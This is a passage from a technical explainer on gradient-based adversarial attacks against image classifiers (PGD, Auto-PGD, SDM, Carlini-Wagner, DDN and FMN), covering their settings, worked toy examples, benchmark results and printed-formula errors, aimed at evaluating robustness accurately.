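Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For a budget ε of 8 that is 10 steps, and for 16 it is 20. They chose this rule by judgement so that the image could reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation. On ImageNet, they report that the iterative attacks used much finer perturbations than FGSM and did not destroy the content of the image at large budgets. The basic version stopped improving at a budget of about 48.

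### How each setting can spoil the attack

PGD has more settings than FGSM, and a poor choice of any of them can make a model look more robust than it is. The rows below show how step size affects the attack in the curved example. Each run starts from zero with a budget of 0.2.

| Step size | Margin after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
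| 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

With a step size of 0.01, the attack moves in the right direction but runs out of steps. It would have succeeded at the sixth step. With 0.1, it succeeds but never reaches the lowest margin, because d2 alternates between 0 and 0.1 and never equals 0.05. With 0.4, which is twice the budget, every step moves d2 from one edge of the ball to the other, and the attack would fail however long it ran.

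The row for 0.2 shows why the attacker should keep the best point. The margin alternates between 0.30 and −0.10, so a program that returns the last point reports failure after three steps and success after four, while one that keeps the best point reports success in both cases.

The image with the highest loss is not always the best one to keep, because the model may still classify it correctly. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of one image in a ten-class problem. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and its strongest rival 20%, so the model is right, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 35% and the rival 57%, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 1.057. The first loss is higher because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. The model is still right in that case because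 the remaining probability is spread over many rivals. An attack that stores only the highest-loss image would discard the successful one, so it should rank any misclassified image above any correctly classified one.

The step size and number of steps have to be chosen together, because their product limits how far each coordinate can move. The edge of an l-infinity ball is ε away from the original image, but from a random start the opposite edge can be up to 2ε away. Published settings vary a good deal in how large this product is relative to ε.

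| Attack | Budget | Step size | Steps | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, testing | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |

The MNIST setting is less restrictive than it looks because a pure black or white pixel can move in only one direction, so its permitted interval is ε wide, not 2ε. In the CIFAR-10 training attack, the steps add up to slightly less than the full width of the interval. Seven steps were enough to train a useful defence, but increasing the attack to 20 steps reduced the same network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

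A common check on the number of steps is whether the loss has stopped rising. Durgule found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing. But a flat curve is weak evidence that the attack has found the worst case. In the table above, the margin for a step size of 0.1 stays at the wrong value from the second step on. Croce and Hein also saw the loss plateau on larger networks, after a few steps for all but extremely small step sizes. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

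Restarts help when different starting points lead to different results. If one start in ten leads to an adversarial example, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of finding at least one. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, going from one start to 20, with 40 steps per run, lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. Restarts wouldn't help in the curved example because it has a single valley. They also can't correct a bad step size. With a step size of 0.4, every run in that example soon alternates between the same two points.

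### The search from 100,000 starting points

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima inside the ball, and gradient steps stop at a nearby one. Earlier researchers had therefore regarded the inner maximisation as intractable and used linear approximations such as FGSM instead. To test how serious the problem is in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball until the loss stopped rising, on both a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

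The final loss values for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the runs ended at different points. The distances between these points were close to those expected between two random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, two random points lie about 1.4 apart in l2 distance, and no permitted perturbation is longer than 1.74. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two maxima but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so a run that reaches one would raise the loss little by reaching another.

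From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly higher maxima than PGD. Gradients are first derivatives, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a model that withstands PGD should withstand every other gradient-based attack within the same limit. Their defence depended on this, because they trained the model against PGD and hoped it would also resist attacks nobody had tried yet.

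The experiment supports a narrower claim than the conjecture. Because PGD was also the search tool, the results show only that runs of PGD agree with one another. Another method might find points that PGD rarely reaches. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. If one start in 100,000 led to such a maximum, a search from 100,000 starts would still have a 37% chance of missing it. The experiment also used only ten images and did not test networks with defences that distort the gradients.

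Two local maxima with almost the same loss can be classified differently when the image is near the decision boundary. That would explain how 20 restarts could lower the MNIST network's accuracy by nearly three percentage points even though the losses were so concentrated.

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adapts

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD keeps PGD's basic step but drops its fixed step size. It starts with large steps to explore the ball and reduces them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of steps.

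The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball. The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

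After halving the step size, it continues from the best point found so far. If it halves at every checkpoint, the step size is ε/4 after step 57 and ε/64 after step 93.

Auto-PGD also has a momentum term. It first computes an ordinary PGD proposal z, and then moves by three quarters of the way to z plus one quarter of its own previous move, projecting the result again:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75(z − x⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵗ⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) ).

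In the curved example, plain PGD with a step size of 0.4 alternated indefinitely between margins of 0.30 and 1.10. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size, and its first point also has a margin of 0.30. The second update then moves d2 to −0.05 instead of −0.2, for a margin of 0.05, and the third moves it to 0.075, for a margin of −0.14, which makes the point an adversarial example. The fourth overshoots and returns the margin to 0.30, but the attack still has the adversarial example because it stores its best point. The uneven progress will make it halve the step size at the first checkpoint.

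Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts, so all of them used about the same amount of computation. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. This is a demanding comparison because the best version differs from model to model, and a user would have to run all six to find it. But the average gain was small. The best single setting, momentum with a step size of ε/4, reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%.

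Results vary widely between defences, which the average does not show. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, using PGD without momentum. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Defence | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 | 43.30 |
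| Training on feature-scattering attacks | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 62.03 |
| Restricting the network's hidden layers | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 4.48 |

The conjecture holds up well on the first model, where a better step rule gains only about a quarter of a point. On the third, the choice of fixed step size changes the result by ten points, and the crudest choice, 2ε, beats Auto-PGD. A step of 2ε moves every coordinate that has a non-zero gradient to an edge of the ball, so the attack only jumps between corners. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences have made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps, and that the jumps work as a partly informed random search. Testing that model with only the usual ε/4 step, or only Auto-PGD with this loss, would have overstated its robustness.

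### A 2026 attack and its compute budget

The conjecture can be read narrowly, as a claim that no first-order method finds much higher values of the same loss, or broadly, as a claim that a model which survives PGD is safe from all gradient-based attacks, including those that maximize some other function of the scores. The broad claim is false for at least some models. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 85.6% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but under 1% when Auto-PGD used the margin as its loss instead.

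Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which Liu and colleagues published as a preprint in May 2026, belongs to this second kind of challenge. It keeps PGD's sign step and projection but changes the loss from stage to stage. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages raise the probability of the strongest wrong class by lowering that of the second most likely class, then the third, and so on. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. A 500-step run has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage.

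The preprint gives every attack 500 steps, which Auto-PGD divides into ten starts of 50 steps each. The table below gives percentage success rates against a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a distance limit of 8/255. MART and HAT are later variants of adversarial training.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 | 46.91 |
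| Auto-PGD | 57.28 | 49.37 | 47.66 |
| Carlini-Wagner, held to the same limit | 56.28 | 53.70 | 50.63 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 | 52.92 |

SDM leads PGD by 2.2 points on the standard model and by about six on MART and HAT. Much of the larger gap seems to come from the objective rather than SDM's schedule, since the Carlini-Wagner attack closes most of it on MART and more than half on HAT.

Comparing SDM and PGD at equal step counts is fair here because an SDM step took only about 10% longer than a PGD step on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues chose the schedule on some of the same defended networks they used for scoring, but at 50 steps the four schedules they tried differed by only about 0.03 points on average, so that choice can't account for a lead of several points. On the CIFAR models, SDM's success rate averaged 0.25 points lower than that of AutoAttack, a standard ensemble that includes Auto-PGD,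 but SDM used 15–20% of the computation.

In the preprint's reported figures, Auto-PGD beats SDM at the larger budgets, although the text describes SDM as the strongest attack at every budget. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%. The preprint also reports that SDM leads PGD by about six points under l2. However, the printed l2 update takes the sign of a gradient already scaled to length 1, which contradicts the accompanying description and would make each step far longer than the stated 0.2. This may be a misprint, but the l2 figures are harder to rely on until someone reproduces them.

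The most direct evidence on the conjecture comes from counting the images on which each attack fooled the standard adversarially trained ResNet-34. Auto-PGD succeeded on nearly every image that PGD did, plus another 0.73% of the test set. SDM succeeded on a further 1.51% that Auto-PGD had missed. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack had almost equal success rates, but each succeeded on between 1.5% and 2% of the test set where the other failed. On a conventionally trained defence, nine years of improvements have raised the attack success rate by about two percentage points, which is close to what Mądry and colleagues predicted. Even there, PGD missed some vulnerable images after 500 steps.

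## The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack: searching for the smallest change

PGD works within a fixed distance limit. The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack instead tackles the minimum-norm problem, here with a chosen target class t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where C(x + δ) is the model's predicted class.

The condition on the predicted class makes the problem hard. The prediction is constant within a region of images and jumps at the boundary, so its derivative is zero inside the region and doesn't exist at the boundary. As Cinà and colleagues point out, this means gradient descent can't solve the problem directly. Projection doesn't help either. PGD can project onto a ball because a short formula gives the nearest point in it, but projecting onto the set of images that the model assigns to t would mean finding the nearest such image, which is the original problem. For this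 reason, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, consider finding the closest adversarial example harder than finding the worst one within a fixed distance.

### From a condition to a penalty

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or less when the model assigns the image to t, and positive otherwise. Their preferred function uses the logits. If Zᵢ is the logit of class i and x′ is the changed image, then

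f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The first term is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It falls steadily as the target's logit catches up, so its gradient is useful long before the prediction changes. f stops falling once the target's logit leads by κ (kappa), which is zero or more. With κ = 0, this happens as soon as the two logits are equal, while a larger κ makes the attack continue past that point.

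For an untargeted attack, the first term becomes the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. An attacker who accepts any wrong class can also run the targeted form. Scionis and colleagues note that the target then only guides the search, and any misclassification it finds counts as a success.

The attack then moves f into the quantity to minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

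The weight c controls the trade-off between keeping the distortion small and lowering f. Optimisation researchers call minimising this kind of weighted sum a penalty method. The L-BFGS method also minimises a weighted sum, but Carlini and Wagner changed the loss, the treatment of the pixel limits and the optimiser.

On the four-pixel classifier, with class B as the target and κ = 0, f is the margin 0.9 + w·δ until it reaches zero. While the margin is positive, the sum has its minimum where 2δ + cw = 0, so the solution is

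δ = −(c/2)w.

This perturbation has length 2.5c and leaves a margin of 0.9 − 12.5c.

| c | Distortion | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.775 | class A, so the attack fails |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.275 | class A, so the attack fails |
| 0.072 | 0.18 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 | on the boundary |

At c = 0.072 the attack reaches the exact minimum of 0.18 found earlier. Raising c further doesn't change the solution, because f is flat past the boundary and any extra distance would only increase the sum. In practice the attack must go very slightly past the boundary, because a tie between A and B doesn't count as a success.

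With κ = 0.5, the margin has to fall from 0.9 to −0.5. That requires a distortion of 1.4/5 = 0.28 and a c of at least 0.112, and it gives class B a probability of 62%. The extra 0.10 of distortion makes the misclassification more confident, so an attacker who wants the smallest change sets κ to 0, as Carlini and Wagner did for their measurements.

Squaring the distance makes the attack respond gradually to c. If the sum used the plain length r, its value along the best direction would be r + c(0.9 − 5r). For any c below 0.2 this is lowest at r = 0, so the image wouldn't move, and for any c above 0.2 the image would move all the way to the boundary. The squared distance grows very slowly near the original image, so even a small c moves the image a little.

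A single scaled gradient step would also have solved the four-pixel problem, because the classifier is linear. The curved margin from the discussion of PGD, 0.05 − d1 + 20(d2 − 0.05)², is a better test. A gradient step from the original image raises d2 twice as much as d1. Along that line the margin never falls below 0.022, so no step length succeeds. The penalty method follows the gradient as it changes. With c at 0.11 or more, its solution is the boundary point (0.055, 0.034), which is 0.065 from the original image. FGSM's line first reaches the boundary at (0.05, 0.05), which is 0.071 away.

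### Keeping the pixels valid

Pixel values must still stay within their limits, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing this. The simplest is to clip the pixels after each gradient step, as PGD does. Clipping can interfere with momentum, because the optimiser's stored steps no longer match the path the image took.

Another method leaves the stored pixel values unrestricted and clips them only when computing f. This avoids the conflict with momentum, but a pixel can get stuck. If its stored value has drifted to 1.3, the model receives 1.0, and a small change to the stored value has no effect on f, so the gradient for that pixel is zero even if darkening it would help.

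The finished l2 attack instead changes the variables. It gives each pixel an unrestricted number uᵢ and sets

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ stays between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can adjust u freely. A mid-grey pixel corresponds to u = 0. In the l2 answer for the four-pixel image, pixel 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.356, which moves its u from 0 to −0.296.

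The change of variables makes pixels near the ends of the range move more slowly. A small change in uᵢ changes the pixel by 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ) times as much. That factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but 0.039 for a nearly white one at 0.98, which therefore moves about 13 times more slowly. For a completely black or white pixel, uᵢ would have to be infinite. Carlini and Wagner adjust the factor of ½ slightly to avoid dividing by zero. This adjustment matters on MNIST, where most pixels are pure black.

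Carlini and Wagner optimise with Adam, a form of gradient descent that combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

### The test of seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner chose f by experiment. They tested each of seven candidate functions with each of the three ways of handling the pixel limits, using 1,000 MNIST instances. For each instance they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 Adam steps for each value. The table gives the average l2 distortion and the success rate for random targets.

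| Function to minimise | Tanh variables | Clipping inside f | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Probability difference, stopping at zero | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Probability difference, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
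| Logarithm of the target's probability, shifted | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| **Logit difference, stopping at zero** | **3.47 (100%)** | **4.11 (100%)** | **3.41 (100%)** |
| Logit difference, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The probability difference has the lowest average distortion in the tanh column, 3.22, but it succeeded in only 44% of cases. The averages leave out failures, and the successful cases were probably the easier ones. Among the functions that always succeeded, the logit difference gave the smallest distortion with all three methods, and cross-entropy gave the largest.

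With the logit difference, clipping after each step gave a slightly lower average distortion than the tanh variables, 3.41 compared with 3.47. Clipping inside f was clearly worse. The tanh variables have the advantage of working with any optimiser.

These figures are better for ranking the functions than for judging how small a successful change to an MNIST digit can be. The same paper reports an average of 1.76 for the finished l2 attack on MNIST with random targets. Its square, 3.10, is close to 3.47, so the table may contain squared distances, though the paper labels them l2 distortion. If so, the gap between cross-entropy and the logit difference is about 12% rather than 25%.

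Two of the printed formulas contain slips that would break an attack. The cross-entropy formula has the wrong sign, so minimising it would push the image away from the target. The shifted logarithm formula contains log(2p − 2), where p is the target's probability. Since p cannot exceed 1, the value of 2p − 2 is never positive and the logarithm is undefined. The intended formula was probably −log(2p), which reaches zero when p is 0.5. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) prints the Carlini-Wagner penalty with a minimum in place of the outer maximum. With κ = 0, that version would be flat until the attack succeeded, so the image would never change.

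### Why one weight suits some functions and not others

Each run keeps c fixed, which works well only if the gradient of f stays roughly the same size relative to that of the distance term. The logit difference meets this condition because logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the logit difference is w at every point before the boundary.

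As the target's logit rises steadily, its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first and steep near the boundary. With two classes and a target logit that trails by 14, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and a small rise in the logit increases it by less than a millionth of that rise. At the boundary, the same rise has about 300,000 times the effect. If f uses probabilities, a value of c large enough to move the image at the start is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the attack takes whichever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distortion.

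Carlini and Wagner measured similar growth in the average gradient, from 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) near the original image to one half at the closest adversarial example. The average c was a million for the function based on how far the target's probability falls below 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner extend this explanation to cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit the cross-entropy for a target class. The logarithm undoes the flattening, so the gradient on the target's logit is largest when the target's probability is close to zero. Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it keeps falling after the prediction has changed. On the four-pixel image, cross-entropy with c = 0.144 reaches the boundary at the minimum distortion of 0.18. Doubling c moves the image past the boundary and raises the distortion to 0.28, whereas with the logit difference the distortion stays at 0.18 for any c above its threshold.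 A precise search over c would remove most of this excess distortion, so this weakness may explain only part of the gap that Carlini and Wagner measured.

Because of the choice of f, the attack's published code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), requires a model that returns its scores before softmax. If the user supplies a model that ends in softmax, the program will instead compute a probability difference, the kind of objective that failed in more than half of the tanh runs.

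### The search over c

The right c differs between images and isn't known in advance. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image stays in its original class, while a c that is too large usually produces a successful attack but may add more distortion than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though distortion grew as c increased.

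In the four-pixel example, a large c did no harm to the exact solution, but the attack has to reach that solution by gradient steps. With c = 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step of plain gradient descent has length 0.5, nearly three times the distance to the boundary. The distance term then shortens the perturbation by 2% per step, so the image takes about 50 steps to return to the boundary along the same line. In a deep network, a first step that long could carry the image across a more distant part of the boundary, and the attack might then settle there.

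To find the smallest c that works, the attack runs the whole optimisation for one value of c, then lowers c after a success or raises it after a failure and runs it again. It keeps the successful image closest to the original from all the runs. Carlini and Wagner compared the distortion from the smallest working c with the distortion from the best c for each image. The distortion was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

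Trying 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each takes 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. PGD with 20 steps and five starts takes 100. Many of the attack's steps are a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result inside 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. Rony and colleagues later used nine values of c and stopped runs early when they ceased to improve. The attack still used an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST, and attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

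Users often shorten the search, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Rony and colleagues measured the effect of limiting the attack to a total of 100 steps, after tuning the learning rate and the starting c for these short runs.

| Search | ImageNet, any wrong class: average l2 distortion | MNIST, hardest target: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 0.47 | 100% |
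| 4 values of c, 25 steps each | 1.58 | 69.9% |
| 1 value of c, 100 steps | 0.99 | 31.7% |

On ImageNet, the shortest runs more than tripled the distortion. Using all 100 steps on one value of c gave a smaller distortion than splitting them across four values, but on MNIST this approach failed against most of the hardest targets.

A poor starting value can waste much of the search. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from about 0.0005 to 32, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values. By default, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* tries five values of c, starting at 0.01, with at most 1,000 steps each. If such a search doubled c after every failure, it would reach only 0.16 by the fifth value. Multiplying by ten instead would take it to 100, but leave no tries to test smaller values. *l2 attack*,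 an adapted copy of the original program, starts lower, at 0.001.

The Carlini-Wagner attack can greatly overestimate the smallest change needed to fool an adversarially trained network. Pintor and colleagues ran it on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with nine values of c and up to 250 steps for each. The median distortion was 4.22, even though they kept the best of several settings for every image. Rony and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps per value against the same defence and got 2.11. A newer attack by Pintor and colleagues reached 1.23, so the short Carlini-Wagner run had overestimated the network's robustness by a factor of at least three.

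Results also vary between implementations of the attack. Cinà and colleagues gave each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, including the search over c. They scored it by how close it came to the smallest perturbations found by any attack in their benchmark. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, five libraries' implementations scored between 44.8% and 95.2%.

### Local minima and rounding

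Even with a good c, gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. The nearest boundary might lie behind a small rise in f, while the gradient at the original image leads towards a boundary farther away. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by restarting from several random points in a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

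The attack treats pixels as real numbers, so the attacker must round the result to 8-bit levels. Rounding can undo the attack because the result is so close to the boundary. Suppose the attack on the four-pixel image stops at δ = −0.0361w, just past the boundary, with a margin of −0.0025 and a distortion of 0.1805. On the 0-to-255 scale, the four pixels are then 90.68, 145.91, 109.09 and 118.29. Rounding makes them 91, 146, 109 and 118. The margin becomes exactly zero, so the model no longer prefers class B.

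Lowering pixel 4 by one more level, to 117, brings the margin to −0.004, and the attack succeeds again at a distortion of 0.181. Carlini and Wagner repair their images similarly, with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their tests. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. They note that rounding rarely affects FGSM with a step of 0.1, since a change that large usually ends farther from the boundary. A small positive κ would also leave some room for rounding but would increase the distortion.

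### Replacing the penalty with an adjustable limit

Later minimum-norm attacks avoid the search over c by combining PGD's projection with a distance limit that changes during the run. If the current image is adversarial, the attack lowers the limit, since a smaller perturbation may be enough. Otherwise, it raises the limit.

Rony and colleagues' Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) applies this idea to l2. It starts with a length ε of 1 and repeats these steps:

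1. Compute the cross-entropy gradient at the current image and scale it to a chosen step length.
2. Add the step to the perturbation.
3. Reduce ε by 5% if the current image is adversarial, or increase it by 5% if not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to 8-bit levels.

DDN returns the closest adversarial image it has seen. The gradient affects only the direction of the perturbation, and its length depends on whether the attack's steps succeed or fail. For a confident model, the gradient of the correct class's cross-entropy can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack. DDN discards the gradient's size, so cross-entropy causes less trouble here than in a penalty. DDN also rounds the image inside the loop, so the final image needs no repair.

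On the four-pixel image, every gradient points the same way, so only the length of the perturbation changes. Without the rounding, ε rises to 1.05 at the first step and then shrinks until step 36, when it reaches 0.174 and the attack falls short of the boundary. The attack then alternates between success and failure. A 5% increase followed by a 5% decrease multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths slowly decrease. At step 49 the attack succeeds at 0.1804, just above the minimum of 0.18.

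The 5% figure follows from the number of steps. A hundred reductions of 5% take ε from 1 to about 0.006, roughly one and a half grey levels in a single pixel, so DDN can reach the smallest change that an 8-bit image allows within 100 steps. On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN came within 5% of the average distortion that the Carlini-Wagner attack reached with 54,007 gradients.

DDN works only for l2, and it always rescales the perturbation to length ε. Pintor and colleagues explain that this hinders the attack from exploring nearby images, particularly under distances that favour changes to few pixels. Their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) instead projects the perturbation into a ball of size ε, so a perturbation already smaller than ε keeps its size. The same method works for l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity with the matching projection.

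FMN uses the logit difference as its loss and estimates the first limits from the gradient. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖_p + margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The added term equals the distance to the boundary when the classifier is linear, so the first estimate is exact for the four-pixel image. In a deep network the estimate is usually wrong, so FMN updates it after every step. *HO-FMN* (2024) instead describes FMN as starting with no limit on the perturbation, so that the attack can explore freely.

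Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it lowers ε by a small percentage after each success and raises it by the same percentage after each failure. After a success, it also caps ε at the smallest distance found so far. The percentage shrinks during the run so that the attack oscillates less across the decision boundary. In the tests by Pintor and colleagues, it fell from 5% or 30% to 0.01%. An attacker can also start FMN from an image of another class, in which case FMN first runs ten steps of binary search along the line between the two images.

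Both attacks still have settings that an attacker can get wrong. FMN scales every gradient by its l2 length, even when it limits another distance, so each step changes individual pixels only slightly. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried first step sizes of 10 to 1,000 for l-infinity, compared with 1 to 10 for the other distances. FMN is the newer attack, but it is not always the stronger one. On another robust MNIST network, its median l2 distortion was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN in its first steps.

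## Finding the smallest l-infinity and l0 changes

In the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, the squared length penalises every changed pixel in proportion to its change, so a single gradient step can shrink all the changes. The l-infinity distance penalises only the largest change, and the l0 distance has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore designed a separate attack for each of these two distances, and both attacks solve a series of easier problems.

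### Why the largest change is hard to reduce

Carlini and Wagner first tried putting the l-infinity distance directly into the weighted sum and minimising c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞. Gradient descent gave very poor results because the distance term acts only on the largest change. If one coordinate has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the term reduces only the first, so the second can grow past it.

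Suppose two coordinates have changed by 0.100 and 0.099. In each step, the f term raises both changes by 0.005, and the distance term lowers the larger one by 0.010. After one step, the changes are 0.095 and 0.104. The second is now larger, so the next step returns them to 0.100 and 0.099. If f depends equally on both coordinates, it never improves, because their sum stays the same. Smaller steps would make the swings smaller, but the distance term would still act on only one coordinate at a time. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the changes to the other 3,071 coordinates could keep growing.

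Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

Changes below τ cost nothing. With τ at 0.09, the penalty would act on both coordinates in the example at once. The attack then lowers τ in rounds:

1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very small value.
2. Minimise the sum by gradient descent, starting from the previous round's solution if there is one.
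3. If the result is not an adversarial example, double c and repeat line 2, giving up once c passes a fixed limit.
4. If every change is smaller than τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and return to line 2. Otherwise, stop and return the last solution that met this condition.

Starting from the previous solution saves many steps, because a slightly lower τ usually requires only a small change to that solution. Carlini and Wagner report that this makes the attack about as fast as their l2 attack with a single starting point.

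The formula in their paper omits the absolute value and penalises δᵢ − τ. As written, it would limit how much a pixel can brighten but not how much it can darken. On the four-pixel image, the attack could darken pixel 1 by 0.225, leave the other pixels unchanged and incur no penalty at any value of τ. The omission is probably a misprint. Both *attack_cw.py*, a third-party program based on Carlini's reference implementation, and Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* use the absolute value.

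### The threshold on the four-pixel image

After 21 reductions, τ is 0.1094. Moving all four pixels by that amount would lower the margin by 9 × 0.1094, or about 0.98, which is more than the 0.9 needed, so the round succeeds. At the next threshold, 0.0985, the same move would lower the margin by only about 0.89. If c is large enough, the attack still crosses the boundary, but at least one pixel must exceed τ. Pixel 1 needs the smallest excess because it has the largest weight, but it still has to move by about 0.102, so the attack stops.

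The result has an l-infinity size between 0.1, the exact minimum, and 0.109. More generally, the last successful τ is at most 11% above the minimum, as long as every round finds a solution when one exists. On a deep network, gradient descent can miss a solution, so the error can be larger.

Both third-party programs skip some of the rounds. After a success, they lower τ to the largest change the attack made, if that is smaller, and then multiply τ by 0.9. Suppose the first round ends at the l2 answer, whose largest change is 0.144. If each solution uses all of its threshold, the next thresholds are 0.130, 0.117 and 0.105, and the attack fails at 0.094. Both programs stop once τ reaches 1/256, about one grey level.

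They also accept a round as soon as the classification changes, without checking that every change is below τ. Villalba's program keeps the newest adversarial image even if the largest change in an earlier one was smaller, so it can return a worse image than the best one it found. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring each successful image and keeping the one closest to the original.

### A search over budgets with PGD

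A binary search over budgets with PGD can solve the same problem without c or τ. On the four-pixel image, a search between 0 and 0.5 takes eight runs to place the minimum between 0.0996 and 0.1016. At 20 steps per run, the search computes 160 gradients.

Both methods gradually lower a limit on the largest change. PGD enforces its limit after every step, while the Carlini-Wagner attack allows changes above its limit, τ, during a round but penalizes them. This lets the attack search more widely, but it also needs a suitable c and enough steps to bring the changes back below τ.

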